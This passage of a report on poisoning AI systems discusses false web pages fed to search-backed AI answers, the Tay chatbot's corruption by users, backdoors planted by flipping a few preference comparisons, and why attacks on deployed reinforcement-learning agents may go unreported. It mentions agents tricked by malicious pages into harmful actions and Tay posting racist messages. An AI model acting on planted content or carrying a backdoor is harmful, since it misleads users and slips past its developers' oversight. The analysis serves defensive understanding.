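The dates strongly favour this explanation. Dellinger reported the false answer on June 25, 18 days after the supposed death, and listed the models that DuckDuckGo used. At least three of them (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b) came out in 2025, so their original training can't have included a post from June 2026. The answer also appeared to be fixed by August. DuckDuckGo could do that by dropping a false page or ranking it lower, but removing a false claim from a model's weights usually takes more training.

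Switching off search would settle most such cases. A model that had only retrieved the false claim from a web page would stop repeating it, while one that had learned it in training would probably continue. Neither Dellinger nor AdNews reported such a test.

*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) gives a similar example in which Google's AI Overviews, as recently as February 2026, described Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Invented subjects are especially easy to plant in search results because no accurate page contradicts the false ones. Wilkowski doubts that such tricks amount to real resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

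False pages can still end up in training data later. A crawler may collect the rabies posts for a future model, though that model would also learn from many pages in which Trump is alive after June 7. The risk may be greater when developers train a new agent on records of an older agent browsing the live web. If a malicious page tricked the older agent into a harmful action, that action becomes an example for the new agent to copy.

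### Tay and corrupted user feedback

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of users corrupting a system after its release. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Some of the most widely quoted messages came from a "repeat after me" feature that made Tay echo whatever a user typed, so they aren't evidence that Tay learned from users. Tay also produced offensive replies without that command, and these may have reflected earlier conversations. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but didn't explain how the attack worked.

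Tay shows that many users will try to corrupt a chatbot if they get the chance, but not that they can change a model through the ratings and comparisons that developers now use in post-training. Sanderson and colleagues needed to flip only a few comparisons to plant a backdoor, but they had direct access to the data. The share of a real product's feedback that a group of outsiders could control is unknown.

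### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

None of these incidents involved a deployed robot, vehicle or other controller trained with reinforcement learning. Rathbun and colleagues believed their own robot tests were the first of their kind, so they presumably knew of no such attack either. One possible explanation is that many such agents stop learning before they are deployed, so outsiders have no live rewards to falsify. An attacker would instead need access to the recorded data, the simulator or the finished model.

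Successful attacks could have gone unnoticed. A robot that hits a wall because of a backdoor looks much like one with a faulty sensor. The company that owns it may have no record of which data caused the behaviour, and little reason to publish what it finds. If each successful attack independently had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that ten attacks all stayed hidden.

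The lack of reports is stronger evidence that indiscriminate poisoning has not occurred, because routine tests would usually reveal the damage. But developers might blame the damage on a bad batch of data and retrain without learning that somebody had poisoned it.
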